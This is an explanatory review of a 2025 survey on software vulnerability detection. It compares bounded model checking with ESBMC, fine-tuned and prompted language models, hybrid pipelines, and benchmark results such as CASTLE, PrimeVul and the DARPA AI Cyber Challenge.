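# Vulnerability detection from formal verification to large language models: the 2025 survey by Tihanyi, Cordeiro and colleagues

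## What the survey covers and how it classifies the methods

Vulnerability detection is the search for flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. For example, a program that does not check the length of an input may let an attacker overwrite memory that belongs to another part of the program. Developers and security analysts look for such flaws by reading the code, running it on unusual inputs, or proving mathematically that certain kinds of failure cannot occur. In recent years they have also used large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text and code that produce text in response to a prompt.

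In *Vulnerability Detection*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) compare formal verification, which uses mathematical methods, with LLMs and with hybrid approaches, in which an LLM proposes something and a formal tool checks it. They argue for the hybrids. The seven authors work in Hungary, Norway, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria, Britain and Brazil. Norbert Tihanyi, of Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is the first author, and Lucas Cordeiro, of the University of Manchester and the Federal University of Amazonas, is the last. The paper is subtitled "A Comprehensive Overview" but is short, at 15 pages, five of them references.

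Tihanyi, Cordeiro and colleagues posted *Vulnerability Detection* on the preprint server arXiv on 13 March 2025, and its record there shows no revision. A later version appeared in print under the same title, as chapter 3 of *Adversarial Example Detection and Mitigation Using Machine Learning*, a collection on attacks against AI systems. Cordeiro edited the book with Nowroozi and Taheri, and Springer published it on 22 January 2026.

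### Terms

Analysts label flaws by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list. For example, CWE-190 is integer overflow, which occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the variable meant to hold it.

A detector can miss a real flaw or report one that does not exist, called a false positive. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the detector reports. If a tool reports ten flaws in code that contains sixteen, and eight of the reports are correct, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Neither figure means much alone. For example, a tool that flags every line of a program has perfect recall.

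Formal verification starts from a property, a precise statement that must hold whenever the program runs, such as "this index stays inside the array". The verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies the property or to find a counterexample, a sequence of program states that leads to a violation. Tihanyi and colleagues give the most attention to bounded model checking (BMC), which looks for a violation among all runs up to a fixed length. It does this using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays has a solution.

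Tihanyi, Cordeiro and colleagues prefer the verifier ESBMC (the Efficient SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checker), whose development Cordeiro leads. According to ESBMC's *Documentation*, its default checks include array bounds, illegal pointers, integer overflow, division by zero and memory leaks.

### Six categories of testing, three approaches

Tihanyi and colleagues begin with software testing as a whole, which they divide into six categories:

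- Static application security testing (SAST) inspects the code without running it.
- Dynamic application security testing (DAST) examines the behaviour of the running program, and can find problems that appear only under real conditions.
- Interactive application security testing (IAST) combines the two: testers add monitoring code to the application and watch for security problems as it executes.
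- Fuzzing feeds the program unexpected or malformed inputs.
- Penetration testing simulates an attacker, often by hand or with partial automation.
- Formal verification proves that the system meets its requirements or produces a counterexample.

They acknowledge that other researchers classify the methods differently. Some place fuzzing under dynamic testing, some recognise only the first three categories, and some add runtime application self-protection (RASP), a defence built into the application that works while the application runs. Tihanyi and colleagues keep six categories because they think each demands its own expertise and methods. The categories reflect professional specialisms more than logical distinctions, and they can overlap. For example, a bounded model checker inspects code without running it, so it also fits the definition given for SAST.

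LLMs do not have their own category among the six. Tihanyi and colleagues describe them as versatile static code analysers and say that they now play a part in every kind of testing. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* instead sorts the uses of LLMs into static, dynamic and hybrid. There, "hybrid" means combining static and dynamic analysis, whereas Tihanyi and colleagues use it to mean combining an LLM with a formal tool.

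The survey makes little use of the six categories after the introduction. Its body is organized around the three approaches, which it covers at unequal length. Fuzzing and penetration testing, both standard ways of finding vulnerabilities in practice, have no section.

Tihanyi and colleagues devote nearly three pages to LLMs, which they first sort by architecture. Encoder-only models turn code into a representation suited to classification, decoder-only models such as the GPT series generate text, and encoder–decoder models do both. They then list 22 datasets of labelled code, which range from 100 samples to more than a million. They also distinguish fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of vulnerable and safe code, from prompting, in which a user asks the model whether code is vulnerable without training it further. The last subsection covers trends and difficulties.

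The survey covers formal verification in about one page, without subdivisions. The abstract names model checking and theorem proving as classical techniques, but this page covers only model checking, including its origins in 1981 and 1982 and the bounded variant of 1999. The survey discusses theorem provers later, in combination with LLMs.

The survey covers hybrid approaches in a little over two pages, under two headings. "LLM-assisted formal verification" covers systems in which the model writes material that a verifier needs, such as a property or a loop invariant (a statement that is true before a loop and after every pass through it). It also covers systems that return the verifier's output to the model for another attempt. "End-to-end hybrid pipelines" covers systems that link detection to later steps. The main example is ESBMC-AI, which combines ESBMC with an LLM that repairs the flaws.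 The headings overlap, and PropertyGPT and CryptoFormalEval appear under both.

### Two small programs

The paper includes one original experiment as motivation. Tihanyi and colleagues wrote two C programs without vulnerabilities, each about a dozen lines long. One was meant to be hard for LLMs and the other for formal verification.

The first program holds an array of ten numbers between 1,019 and 1,311. An outer loop runs 440 times. On each pass an inner loop takes eight of the ten numbers and, for each number *a*, adds *a*² + 8*a* to a running total. The total sits in an unsigned integer, which on ordinary machines has 32 bits and can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. One pass of the outer loop contributes 9,737,136, so the final total is

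440 × 9,737,136 = 4,284,339,840,

or 99.75% of the limit. One further pass would still fit, and a second would not.

Tihanyi and colleagues gave the code to GPT-4o and o1, both from OpenAI, and to R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. o1 and R1 are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The prompt told each model to act as a security analyst and list the vulnerable lines with their CWE identifiers, or return an empty list if there were none. All three models wrongly reported an integer overflow (CWE-190). ESBMC cleared the program in 0.73 seconds on an ordinary laptop. The paper does not give the options used to run ESBMC. These would normally matter, because C allows unsigned numbers to wrap round and verifiers often check for this only on request, but the sum above confirms the verdict.

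The second program starts a variable at zero and adds to it every whole number from 0 up to 999,999,999, in a loop of 10⁹ passes. ESBMC handled this loop by unrolling it, that is, by writing out each pass as a separate step for the solver. The first million passes took 46 seconds. At that rate the whole loop would need about 12.7 hours, along with a very large amount of memory. Yet the program is plainly safe to anyone who remembers the formula for such a sum:

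0 + 1 + … + (10⁹ − 1) = 10⁹ × (10⁹ − 1) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷.

The variable can hold about eighteen times as much. Tihanyi and colleagues write that an LLM easily recognises that this code has no vulnerabilities, but they do not report what any of the three models answered.

The two programs are enough to refute a general claim, which takes only one counterexample. Three well-known models of 2024 and early 2025 raised a false alarm where the answer depended on exact arithmetic, and plain unrolling is a poor way to verify a long loop. The programs don't show how often either problem occurs in real code, because Tihanyi, Cordeiro and colleagues chose each one to expose a weakness they already knew about. They also do not say how many times they prompted each model, and an LLM may give different answers to the same prompt.

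The more serious limitation is that both programs are safe, so the experiment can reveal false positives but not missed flaws. It therefore doesn't measure recall, and a detector that never reported a flaw would get full marks on both programs.

Neither program takes any input, so each has exactly one possible run. A developer could settle the first question by compiling the program, running it and checking the total with wider variables. They could settle the second the same way, and the program would finish within seconds. The great advantage of formal verification over testing is that it covers all inputs at once, which doesn't help with programs that take none. An LLM with permission to execute code could also have run the first program. Tihanyi and colleagues themselves link such errors to exact calculation without suitable tools.

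The figure of 12.7 hours also needs care, because it is an extrapolation and applies to one way of using ESBMC. In *ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) describe another way, k-induction. This proof rule can establish a property for runs of any length without unrolling the whole loop, sometimes with an additional invariant. The 2025 paper does not report trying it on the second program. Since the authors ran the LLMs and the verifier separately, the experiment gives a reason to try combining them but no evidence that the combination works. Several of the authors took part in a much larger comparison on CASTLE, a benchmark of small C programs, and that comparison is a better guide to how the tools perform.

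### A narrative survey by interested authors

*Vulnerability Detection* is a narrative overview, in which experts select the work they consider important. Unlike many surveys in software engineering, it does not list the databases searched, the search terms, or the grounds for keeping or rejecting a paper. In Cordeiro's later survey of his own tool, by contrast, Dantas and colleagues report a search of five databases on 21 May 2026, which returned 2,136 candidate records (about 1,602 without duplicates), and they arrive at 107 sources. Readers of the 2025 survey cannot reconstruct why one study is included and another is not. Its individual statements may still be correct, but the number of successes it lists for an approach does not measure how often that approach succeeds.

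The paper also lacks a section on open problems. Part of a subsection covers the difficulties of LLMs, while most of the limits of formal verification appear in the introduction, well away from the page on formal verification itself. The closing paragraph on hybrids covers no problems specific to them.

Eleven of the survey's 59 references share at least one author with it. Some self-citation is natural in a small field, but it is more noticeable where the survey's argument depends on the choice of example. Both examples of formal verification applied to real software, one on Arm's security architecture and one on open-source C projects, come from papers that Cordeiro co-authored. ESBMC-AI, the leading example of a complete pipeline, is the work of four of the survey's seven authors and two colleagues.

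Cordeiro has a considerable stake in the subject. According to the University of Manchester, he is a full professor there, leads its Systems and Software Security group and directs its Arm Centre of Excellence. The 2025 paper has no conflict-of-interest statement, but the 2026 survey does. In it, Dantas and colleagues identify him as ESBMC's founding developer and lead researcher and as a co-founder of VeriBee. They call these relationships "direct conflicts of interest that readers should weigh".

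VeriBee sells small and medium-sized businesses a security product that combines fuzzing with BMC and builds on ESBMC's internals. Its founders incorporated it in 2025, so it may not yet have existed when the survey appeared in March. Academic interest in ESBMC predates the company. Dantas and colleagues count at least £9.3 million and €4.98 million in public grants, some shared among several institutions, for projects that used ESBMC as a primary verification tool. The earliest of these projects began in 2020.

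## How formal verification finds a flaw, and where it stops

Bounded model checking translates a question about a program into a logical formula. The verifier treats the program as a transition system, a set of states with the permitted steps between them. Each state records the next instruction and the current value of every variable. The verifier copies out each loop a fixed number of times and renames the variables in each copy, so a counter *i* becomes *i*₁, *i*₂, *i*₃ and so on. It then adds the negation of the property being checked and gives the resulting formula to an SMT solver.

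Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues, in *A New Era in Software Security*, write the formula for runs of up to *k* states like this:

BMC(*k*) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

- s₁, …, sₖ are the successive states of a run.
- I(s₁) is true if the program can start in state s₁.
- T(s₁, s₂) is true if the program can move from s₁ to s₂ in one step.
- φ(s₁) is true if s₁ satisfies the property.
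- The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

The formula therefore describes a run that starts in a valid initial state, follows the program at every step and violates the property within its first *k* states. If the formula is satisfiable, such a run exists, and the verifier extracts a counterexample from the values the solver finds. If it is unsatisfiable, no run violates the property within its first *k* states, but a longer run might.

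No algorithm can verify every possible program. Kleine Büning, Balyo and Sinz (2018) explain in *Unbounded Software Model Checking with Incremental SAT-Solving* that bounding the search makes the problem solvable. The bound also limits what the search covers. If a verifier raises the bound one step at a time, the first counterexample it finds is the shortest.

### An array with four cells

As an illustration, consider this fragment of C:

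```c
int a[4];
for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

The array has cells 0 to 3, so the loop goes one cell too far. The property φ is that 0 ≤ *i* < 4 whenever the program writes to the array. Each state stands for one pass of the loop, so I(s₁) is the equation *i*₁ = 0, and each T requires the counter to rise by one without exceeding 4.

With *k* = 4, the counter takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. None of them violates φ, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the flaw goes undetected. With *k* = 5, the solver can also use *i*₅ = 4, which violates φ, so the formula is satisfiable and the counterexample is *i* = 4.

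Now correct the loop by changing `i <= 4` to `i < 4`. A bounded model checker can prove the new version safe by copying out four passes and checking that a fifth is impossible. It makes this last check with an unwinding assertion, which fails if a loop can continue past the bound. The work grows with the number of passes, however, and a loop invariant avoids that. A suitable invariant here is 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 4, taken just before each test of the loop condition. The proof needs three checks:

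- **It is true at the start.** The counter begins at 0.
- **Each pass preserves it.** The loop continues only if *i* < 4, so adding one gives at most 4.
- **It is strong enough.** The program writes to the array only when 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 4 and *i* < 4 are both true, and together they give φ.

Each of these checks involves at most one pass, so the proof would be no longer for an array of a billion cells. With the same reasoning, a verifier could avoid making 10⁹ copies of the summing loop in the survey's second program. It would not need the exact formula for the sum. Each pass adds less than 10⁹, so the total after *i* passes is at most 10⁹ × *i* and can never exceed 10¹⁸, about a ninth of what the variable can hold.

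Finding the invariant is the hard part. Programmers can write it by hand, static analysis can infer simple ones, and LLMs can suggest candidates. Sometimes k-induction makes an extra invariant unnecessary. *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)* (Rocha, Ismail and colleagues, 2015) describes its three parts. The base case looks for a counterexample within *k* passes. The forward condition checks whether all loops have finished by then, which would make the search exhaustive. The inductive step assumes that the property holds for *k* consecutive passes and checks that it also holds for the next. If the base case finds no counterexample and the inductive step succeeds, the property holds for runs of any length. Ordinary induction assumes the property for only one pass, so a larger *k* gives the solver more assumptions to use in the proof.

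The inductive step can fail on a correct program because it also considers states that no real run reaches. In the summing loop, for example, the solver may start from a total just below the limit, where the next addition overflows. Raising *k* a little does not help, since the solver can start from a slightly smaller total. Adding the invariant excludes these starting states. ESBMC computes ranges for the program's variables for the same purpose, and Dantas and colleagues report that this let version 7.4 prove up to 7% more programs correct with k-induction.

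### Results on real software

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced model checking in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis did so independently in 1982. Later tools stored sets of states in binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs that could still outgrow the available memory. In 1999, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced bounded model checking in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, which replaced the diagrams with solvers for Boolean formulas. CBMC, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, applied the method to C programs.

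Cordeiro began ESBMC as a doctoral researcher at the University of Southampton and presented it in 2009. According to Dantas and colleagues, it used CBMC's front-end, which reads the source code, but replaced the back-end. CBMC reduced everything to Boolean variables, whereas ESBMC used SMT solvers that can reason directly about numbers and arrays.

The survey's industrial example is Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture, which lets cloud customers run software in protected areas called realms. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor keeps the realms apart. Arm specifies what must be true before and after each of the monitor's commands, and its engineers automatically turn these conditions into verification harnesses. A harness is a small program that calls a command with arbitrary inputs and asserts the required result.

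Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying components of Arm Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, ran ESBMC and CBMC on the harnesses for eight commands. The two tools reported the same number of violations for five of them. For the other three, ESBMC reported 23 more:

| Command | ESBMC | CBMC |
|---|---|---|
| Activate a realm | 3 | 0 |
| Destroy a realm | 17 | 1 |
| Destroy data | at least 26 | 22 |

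Tihanyi and colleagues write that this work uncovered specification failures and strengthened the architecture's security. The security claim is hard to support from Wu and colleagues' paper. They had confirmed only one of the new violations, an unsafe conversion of a pointer to an integer, and Arm had already written a fix before the experiment. The conversion can affect other checks in the same harness for destroying a realm, so some of the 16 extra violations there may have the same cause. One of them is a failed unwinding assertion, which shows that a loop could run past the bound and is not in itself a flaw in the code. The researchers were still analysing the rest, because a single counterexample could contain thousands of states. The evidence of a security benefit is better for CBMC, because Arm's engineers had earlier confirmed and fixed several violations that it found.

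The survey also cites LSVerifier, a tool that runs ESBMC on large C projects one function at a time. In *Finding Software Vulnerabilities in Open-Source C Projects via Bounded Model Checking*, de Sousa, de Farias and colleagues (2023) tested it on twelve well-known projects, including OpenSSL, SQLite and Wireshark. It checked Wireshark's 4.2 million lines in under 17 hours on a personal computer. Across the twelve projects, it reported 15,959 violations, mostly invalid pointers.

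The researchers chose the violations they thought most significant and opened 17 issues with the developers, who confirmed eight and fixed four. One fix removed an outdated plugin from VLC, and another removed a neglected library from Wireshark. These figures don't measure the tool's precision, because the 17 issues were not a random sample and some covered several violations. They do show that the method finds real bugs in mature software, and that the number of violations is a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities.

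### Can a counterexample be wrong?

The developers dismissed some of the reports as false positives. LSVerifier can handle large projects because it checks functions in isolation, but it may then test a function with inputs that the rest of the program never gives it. In a library used by the disk tool Rufus, for example, ESBMC found a division by zero that occurs if a certain table has size zero. The developers agreed that this could crash a program, but said that no application should create such a table. De Sousa and colleagues reply that unexpected behaviour is a potential threat until someone has analysed it, and that a simple check would remove it. This is a good argument for defensive programming, but the counterexample shows only that the function can fail, not that an attacker can make the whole program fail.

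In their introduction, Tihanyi and colleagues describe formal verification as "eliminating false positives". In the section on formal verification they twice write "minimizing" instead, which is weaker but correct. A counterexample is a run of the verifier's model of the program. The real program may behave differently if the verifier has a bug, if the harness allows impossible inputs, or if the model of a library function is inaccurate. ESBMC, for instance, relies on models of the C library's mathematical functions. *A New Era in Software Security* acknowledges that implementation errors may remain, and ESBMC produced 32 false positives on the CASTLE benchmark.

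One remedy is to run the real program on the inputs from the counterexample. The prototype in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) does this. If the program runs without failure, the prototype sends the counterexample back to an AI agent, which refines the harness. The system in *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) starts its test from the highest available caller of the suspect function. The dangerous value then has to pass through the program's own code, which helps with the problem LSVerifier's developers met.

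### What a clean result covers

A clean result can also be misleading. In the array example, the faulty loop passes if the bound is four. Unwinding assertions guard against this, but users can switch them off. The repair experiments in *A New Era in Software Security*, for instance, ran ESBMC with a bound of one and no unwinding assertions. Unrolling alone can prove a program correct only if the bound is large enough to unroll every loop completely, which *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017) notes is often impractical.

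Complete unrolling does not help if the harness is wrong. If the harness's assumptions contradict one another, no run satisfies them all, so the verifier has nothing to check and reports no violation. The prototype in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* therefore rejects a clean result unless at least one run reaches the end of the harness. Bugs in the verifier can also hide flaws. CBMC reported no violation in a small program based on the pointer conversion in Arm's firmware, and one of CBMC's developers later confirmed a bug in the tool's memory model.

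A clean result also covers only the properties the verifier checked. Tihanyi and colleagues give SQL injection as an example of a flaw that bounded model checking does not address. In this attack, someone types text into a form and the program passes it to a database as part of a command. Every array index and pointer may be valid, so the usual checks find nothing. To catch the flaw, someone would have to specify which data comes from outside and what the program may do with it, and also model the database library. This is laborious but possible in principle. ESBMC's version for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, detects reentrancy, in which an outside contract calls back before the first call has finished. Its developers made this possible by building such callbacks into the model.

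### Languages and scale

The survey's statement that most verifiers handle few languages, mainly C, C++ and Java, is partly out of date. Dantas and colleagues count nine front-ends for ESBMC: C, two for older and newer C++, CUDA, Solidity, Kotlin, CHERI C, Python and Rust. Each translates its language into a common intermediate form, so the same solvers work for all of them. The Python front-end found a division by zero in the reference specification of the Ethereum blockchain, which the maintainers confirmed and corrected. ESBMC still does not support JavaScript or TypeScript, and supports Java only in part, which excludes much web and business software. Eight of the ten verifiers that Dantas and colleagues compare handle only one or two languages, so the survey's statement still applies to most other tools.

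Scale is a more basic problem. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, which researchers call state explosion. Three 32-bit variables have 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Concurrency adds to the problem because the order of steps can vary. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion.

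Bounded model checking does not list these states one by one, but its formula grows with every copied loop pass, and the solver may run out of time or memory. ESBMC reduces the work in several ways. It can reuse the solver's results from one bound at the next, which made checking more than three times faster for some programs with deep loops. But according to Dantas and colleagues, memory use can become too high to be practical beyond a depth of about 500. For concurrent programs, ESBMC limits how often a run may switch between threads, on the grounds that most concurrency bugs need only a few switches.

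Checking a program in pieces also keeps each formula small, though it produces false alarms like LSVerifier's. A contract for each function, stating what must be true when it is called and what must be true when it returns, would prevent many of them, but someone has to write the contracts.

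## How language models detect flaws, and how well

A language model can check source code for flaws without a harness, contract or loop invariant, even if the code is a fragment that does not compile. Researchers either fine-tune a model for this task or prompt one. According to a review that Tihanyi and colleagues cite, about 73% of recent studies used fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning starts with a model that has learned general patterns from a large body of code. Researchers add a classification head, a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a function into a probability that the function is vulnerable. They then train the model on thousands of labelled functions, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to bring the probabilities closer to the labels. The finished detector gives each function a label, usually without an explanation.

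Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user may include worked examples in the prompt or ask the model to reason step by step. This method needs no training data and works across languages. However, Tihanyi and colleagues note that the wording of the prompt strongly affects the results, that answers can be inconsistent, and that long code may not fit in the model's input.

Whether researchers fine-tune a model or simply prompt it depends partly on the type of model. Encoder-only models such as CodeBERT generally need fine-tuning, and early work often fine-tuned encoder–decoder models such as CodeT5 as well. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4, which had become the preferred type by 2025, can answer a prompt directly. Researchers can also fine-tune them. For example, a team that included Ferrag, Tihanyi and Jain derived SecureFalcon from the decoder-only Falcon-40B, but gave it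 only 121 million parameters and trained it to classify vulnerabilities. The survey reports that SecureFalcon outperformed BERT, RoBERTa and CodeBERT, but does not give the scores.

### Training data and its labels

A fine-tuned detector can learn only from the labelled examples in its training data. Of the 22 datasets in the survey's table, 15 include C or C++. Java, PHP, Python and Solidity have far fewer examples. Tihanyi and colleagues write that buffer overflows and injection attacks are well represented, while concurrency flaws are not.

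The largest dataset, Draper, has 1.27 million samples, but static analysers produced its labels, so it contains their mistakes. Other datasets label the old version of a function as vulnerable if a security patch changed it. This can mislabel harmless functions when the patch also tidied up unrelated code. SVEN, which researchers checked by hand, has a reported label accuracy of 94% but only about 1,600 samples.

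FormAI contains about 331,000 C programs written by LLMs and labelled by ESBMC. A model trained on them learns to predict ESBMC's verdicts, including any false positives. FormAI also cannot be used to find ESBMC's own mistakes, because ESBMC's verdicts are treated as the correct answers. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) points out that the dataset also leaves out SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection, which ESBMC cannot detect. FormAI is still useful for studying the flaws that ESBMC can detect, but a high score on it is not independent evidence that a detector is accurate.

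### Results on older models

The survey reports that even advanced code models reached only about 54.5% balanced accuracy when asked directly. It gives no source for the sentence, but the figure matches Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Machine*, which the survey cites elsewhere. They tested 14 models on 386 vulnerable functions from SVEN and the corrected version of each. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates:

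balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of vulnerable functions labelled correctly + share of safe functions labelled correctly)

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on vulnerable functions and its accuracy on non-vulnerable ones, so a model that calls everything vulnerable scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. StarCoder2, the best of the 14 models, reached 54.5% with its best prompt. GPT-4 Turbo reached 52.9%. It gave the same answer for both versions of a function in 67.4% of pairs, and labelled both correctly in only 18.9%.

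Steenhoek and colleagues then read 300 responses to find out why. The most common problem was that the model overlooked or misunderstood a safety check, such as a test that a pointer is not null. This happened in 80 of the 159 responses that discussed such checks. Errors in arithmetic were rarer, and one of the published examples is doubtful. GPT-4 had warned that a colour-management library might overflow when it multiplied two numbers, each at most 32,767, by the size of a pointer. The researchers counted this as a false alarm because they thought the result would fit in 32 bits. With the eight-byte pointers of modern computers, it does not:

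32,767 × 32,767 × 8 = 8,589,410,312

This is about twice the 32-bit limit, and the result fits only with four-byte pointers. Whether the overflow is dangerous depends on how the library handles the size, but GPT-4's warning was reasonable.

The survey also warns that renaming variables can change a model's verdict. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six fine-tuned models with 11 kinds of edit that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and the models' scores fell. Adding edited programs to the training data recovered about two thirds of the loss when the test used the same kind of edit. It gave no improvement when the test used a different kind, because the models had learned to ignore one irrelevant feature but still relied on others.

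Minor edits to code can change the answers of both prompted and fine-tuned models. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, found that even advanced prompted models such as GPT-4 could give wrong answers in 26% of cases after functions or variables were renamed, and in 17% after library functions were added. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), edits that preserved the code's behavior changed the predictions of two small fine-tuned models, VulBERTa and PLBART, 49% of the time.

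These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and none tested a reasoning model, although Steenhoek and colleagues named o1 and R1 as promising. The results are good evidence that a plausible explanation from an LLM needs checking, but the error rates do not apply to models of late 2026.

### CASTLE

The CASTLE benchmark gives a more direct comparison of models and verifiers. Five of its six authors also wrote the survey, and they posted the two papers in the same week, yet the survey does not cite it. Security experts wrote the benchmark's 250 C programs by hand, and the programs average 42 lines. They cover 25 CWE types, each with six vulnerable programs and four safe ones.

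Dubniczky and colleagues ran 13 static analysers, two formal verifiers and ten LLMs. Their CASTLE score gives five points for finding a flaw, up to five more if the flaw is on a list of the most dangerous types, and two for reporting nothing on a safe program. It subtracts one point for each false report. A perfect detector would score 1,250, and one that never reported anything would score 200.

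| Tool | True positives | False positives | Safe programs with no report | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 53 | 32 | 91 | 62% | 35% | 661 |
| CBMC | 18 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 12% | 536 |
| CodeQL | 45 | 49 | 79 | 48% | 29% | 634 |
| o3-mini | 126 | 73 | 60 | 63% | 78% | 977 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 148 | 166 | 41 | 47% | 90% | 956 |
| GPT-4o | 136 | 116 | 45 | 54% | 76% | 954 |

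The counts behind the recall figures for o3-mini and GPT-4o are inconsistent. True positives and misses should add up to the 150 flaws, as they do for ESBMC and CBMC, but they total 162 for o3-mini and 179 for GPT-4o. According to the paper's text, o3-mini found 126 flaws, which would be 84%. If the count of 36 misses is correct instead, it found 114, or 76%. Either way, it found at least twice as many as ESBMC.

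ESBMC and o3-mini were almost equally precise, and o3-mini found far more flaws, which fits poorly with the survey's picture of precise verifiers and imprecise models. CBMC fits that picture better because it raised no false alarms, but it missed 132 flaws. Verifiers miss flaws partly because some are outside their scope. Dubniczky and colleagues name SQL injection, path traversal, hard-coded credentials and weak cryptography, which account for 24 of the vulnerable programs. Even among the other 126, ESBMC found at most 53, or 42%.

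The verifiers did better on safe code. ESBMC gave no report on 91 of the 100 safe programs, compared with 60 for o3-mini. This matters because most real code is safe, whereas 60% of CASTLE's programs are vulnerable. If only 30 programs in 1,000 had a flaw, about 11% of ESBMC's reports would be correct, compared with about 6% of o3-mini's. These estimates assume that each tool keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate and makes at most one report per program.

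The prompt may also have encouraged false alarms. It told the models they would gain five points for each vulnerability they found and lose one for each false positive. Under that rule, reporting a flaw raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than one in six. A heavier penalty might have produced fewer false positives but more missed vulnerabilities.

Combining tools helped when they had different strengths. ESBMC and CodeQL, which searches code for patterns of insecure data flow, scored 814 together, 23% more than ESBMC alone. This was the best pair of conventional tools, but four of the LLMs scored higher. The researchers did not report a score for an LLM combined with a verifier, the combination the survey recommends.

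LLMs do better on short programs. In a preliminary test, the researchers merged several safe programs into one of more than 400 lines, and the LLMs reported more false positives. When the researchers hid a single flaw in the merged program, most of the models failed to find it reliably. They give no figures for this test, and they expect verifiers to struggle with large programs too.

### From single functions to whole projects

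The most pessimistic recent result comes from BIFOLD, an AI research institute in Berlin. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, compared LLMs with a classifier that saw only 23 simple measurements of each function, such as its number of loops or local variables. They presented the work at ICSE 2026, a leading software engineering conference. The test used PrimeVul, a dataset of 224,533 functions, of which only 6,062 are vulnerable. A detector that called every function safe would therefore be about 97% accurate, so the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

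F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The simple classifier scored 20.3%. UniXcoder, the best fine-tuned model, scored 20.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4o, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 5.3%, barely above the 4.4% for random guessing. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than 90% of the simple classifier's performance, presumably because longer and more complicated functions are more likely to contain mistakes.

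Weissberg and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similarly superficial features. Their evidence is good for the smaller models. When developers had edited a function, changes in the 23 measurements explained 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's predictions, but close to none of it for the two larger fine-tuned models. The researchers suspect these larger models use other simple features but did not identify any.

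The test also gives each model one function at a time, without its callers, the same limitation that led to false alarms from LSVerifier. An agent, which is an LLM that works in a loop with tools, can search a project for the callers, compile the code and run it. The BIFOLD study tested no agents and no general model newer than GPT-4o. In BIFOLD's *Why AI-based vulnerability detection isn’t as advanced as we thought…*, Konrad Rieck, the study's senior author, attributes recent progress less to the LLMs than to their tools and environments. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, because the experiment did not vary the tools.

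Google's agent Big Sleep had found its first real vulnerability by November 2024, a buffer overflow in the database engine SQLite, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped identify another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. Google's threat intelligence team had supplied some of the clues. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to explain how it stopped the attack, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agent contributed.

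The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides better evidence because the organisers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects and knew where they were. In the final, seven automated systems searched the code for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the planted flaws between them, or 86%. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

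To find out how much of this was due to AI, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, where inputs often need a complicated structure. Zhang and colleagues credit the LLMs with most of this advantage, but warn that the systems mixed so many techniques that it is hard to say which technique found a particular flaw. Several teams used LLMs to support fuzzing, by having them write scripts that generated promising inputs, which fuzzers then altered and tried.

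By 2026, models were finding flaws on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, the model had reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the high or critical ones and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real.

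That precision is much higher than o3-mini's 63% on CASTLE, and it was measured on real projects instead of short exercises. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers assessed only findings that the model had rated as serious, and Anthropic does not say how they chose among them. Recall is unknown, since nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain. But the result rules out any general claim that LLMs cannot find vulnerabilities in large programs with high precision.

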